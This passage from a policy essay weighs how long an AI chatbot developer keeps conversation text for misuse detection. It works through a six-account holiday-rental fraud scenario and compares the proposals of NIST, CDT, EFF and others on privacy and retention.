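Fiction may be a general problem for automated checks. Akpinar and colleagues had an AI model check replies from the companion chatbot Replika for claims to have a body, and it flagged 27% of them. Of the flagged replies, 77% contained actions written between asterisks, as in role-play, compared with 25% of the rest. The researchers could not tell whether the model had misread fiction as literal claims.

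They also advise against using their detections, which concern psychological harm, to judge particular users or conversations. The policy here departs from that advice by using scores to choose whose text a person reads, but it does not let the developer ban anyone on scores alone.

### A slow fraud across six accounts

A gang advertises a holiday flat that doesn't exist. It uses six accounts, all set to temporary chats, and sends about two requests a week from each. One account writes the advertisement, another translates messages to guests, and a third drafts excuses for late refunds, all of which a landlord with a real flat might also ask for.

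| Day | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | The classifier gives four medium scores for fraud, spread over three accounts | Software |
| 40 | A fifth score appears. The three accounts share a coded network address, so the software adds their scores together and compares their text. It finds the same flat promised to different guests for the same week | Software |
| 40 | The software searches other recent text for the flat's address and finds three more accounts | Software |
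| 41 | A reviewer reads the 18 exchanges that mention the flat and confirms the fraud | One reviewer, who sees six codes |
| 41 | Two employees look up the accounts and ban them | Two employees |
| 42 | The account holders learn of the ban and can appeal | The gang |

By day 40 the gang has sent about 69 requests, and the text of the first 17 or so has expired, so the developer may never learn about the earliest guests. But the remaining text is enough to stop the fraud, and the case file will still be there if the police ask for it a year later.

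With metadata alone, the developer would have seen six lightly used accounts, three of them at one address. A shared house would look the same, so the developer would have had no reason to act. Only three of the accounts had scores. With scores but no text, the developer might have noticed those three, but no reviewer could have confirmed the fraud. If the developer had kept text for only three days, it would have held about five of the gang's exchanges at a time, and those might not have mentioned the flat.

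Adding scores by network address could also harm innocent people. A university may have hundreds of students behind one address, and five of them could easily ask something suspicious in the same term. The software should not combine scores for addresses with more than, say, 20 accounts, even though a gang could then hide behind a busy address.

If the gang moves to another company's chatbot, the first developer might want to warn that company. It could pass on the false address and the bank details without sharing any conversations. The Frontier Model Forum agreement probably wouldn't cover this, because it is limited to flaws in models, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

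### How published proposals compare

In its draft guide, NIST tells developers to monitor for misuse while protecting users' privacy. It suggests scanning with inexpensive automated methods first and then having people check the results, much as this policy does. None of its six recommendations on monitoring gives a retention period.

In comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) argued that looking for misuse doesn't justify methods that give developers indiscriminate access to users' conversations. It recommended techniques that show developers only anonymised, aggregated prompts. The policy here partly follows this advice. Employees read only text that an alert has flagged, but software examines everyone's text, which CDT might still consider indiscriminate. Aggregated prompts alone would probably not have stopped the holiday fraud, because 18 exchanges are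 too few to stand out and a summary wouldn't identify the account.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) is mainly concerned about government access. It argues that the US Constitution requires a warrant for chat logs, and that AI companies should hold less data that the police could obtain. It also wants companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish the number of demands they receive. The developer could make all three promises without weakening detection.

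The holiday fraud shows why the promise about bulk orders matters. To find the last three accounts, the software searched many people's recent text for one address. The police could demand the same search for a politician's name or a question about abortion pills, which is the kind of misuse Abdalla warns about. Under this policy, the developer could search the last 30 days of text and link the results to accounts. It could also link scores, dates and coded network addresses to accounts for 90 days, and confirmed case files for two years.

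EFF points out that Google supplied the police for years with lists of phones near a given place, then made such searches difficult or impossible to carry out. An AI developer could partly do the same by building its search tool to run only from an open alert, though a court might still order the developer to change the tool.

The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, also encourages governments to minimise retention requirements and not to compel companies to monitor users proactively. A developer could adopt this retention policy voluntarily without conflicting with that advice, but a law that imposed it on every chatbot would conflict.

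Technical standards offer little help so far. Participants in NIST workshops complained that they had no standards for monitoring AI systems after release, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, reached its final draft in spring 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The German engineering association VDE says organisations should keep logs long term only for regulatory or legal purposes, and should set rules for who can read, write or delete them. Keeping a case file for two years would fit that advice if a lawsuit or police investigation were likely, but two years might be too long for a file on an ordinary spammer.

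### Keeping no content at all

Proton, which sells encrypted email and other private services, describes chat logs as an "incredibly rich and intimate map of your identity". On this view, the safest monitoring log contains no conversation text. Thieves, courts and curious employees could not use it to read users' conversations, and the developer would not need a legal basis for storing millions of people's medical questions. Most users would never trigger an alert, so storing their text would not directly benefit them.

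A log without content can still be fair to the novelist. If she had saved her chats, she could send them to the reviewer, and a code like the one Facebook used for reported messages could prove that she hadn't edited them. But the gang would not volunteer its chats.

The developer could recover some of the lost ability to detect misuse by storing coded versions of any street addresses and bank account numbers that appear in prompts. This would have linked the gang's accounts without keeping their text. But it works only for details that someone thought to extract in advance, and a reviewer would still have no text to read before banning six people.

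How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A developer loses very little by keeping no content from a chatbot that can do little more than tidy up emails. Keeping 30 days of text is easier to defend if the chatbot can help someone break into a hospital's network and tests show that the text helps detect such misuse.

### Keeping text for more than 30 days

ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, argues for keeping more. It calls every gap in a log "a future crisis waiting for the wrong question" and cites the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, though that minimum doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

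The holiday fraud is a better argument for keeping text longer. A family that books the flat in March may not discover until July that it doesn't exist. If the gang has avoided detection, both the text and the scores from March will have expired before anyone complains. Keeping text for four months would let the developer use the family's report to find the gang's accounts.

It would also mean storing four times as much text from everyone else. The family still has the gang's messages, and its bank has a record of the payment, so the police don't need the chatbot's developer for all their evidence. The developer could also search its latest 30 days of text for the flat's address, which would work if the gang were still advertising the flat.

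Staged frauds could help the developer decide how long to keep logs. If a 30-day log missed most of the frauds staged over 80 days, and a 90-day log caught them without raising more false alarms, the developer would have a good reason to keep logs longer.
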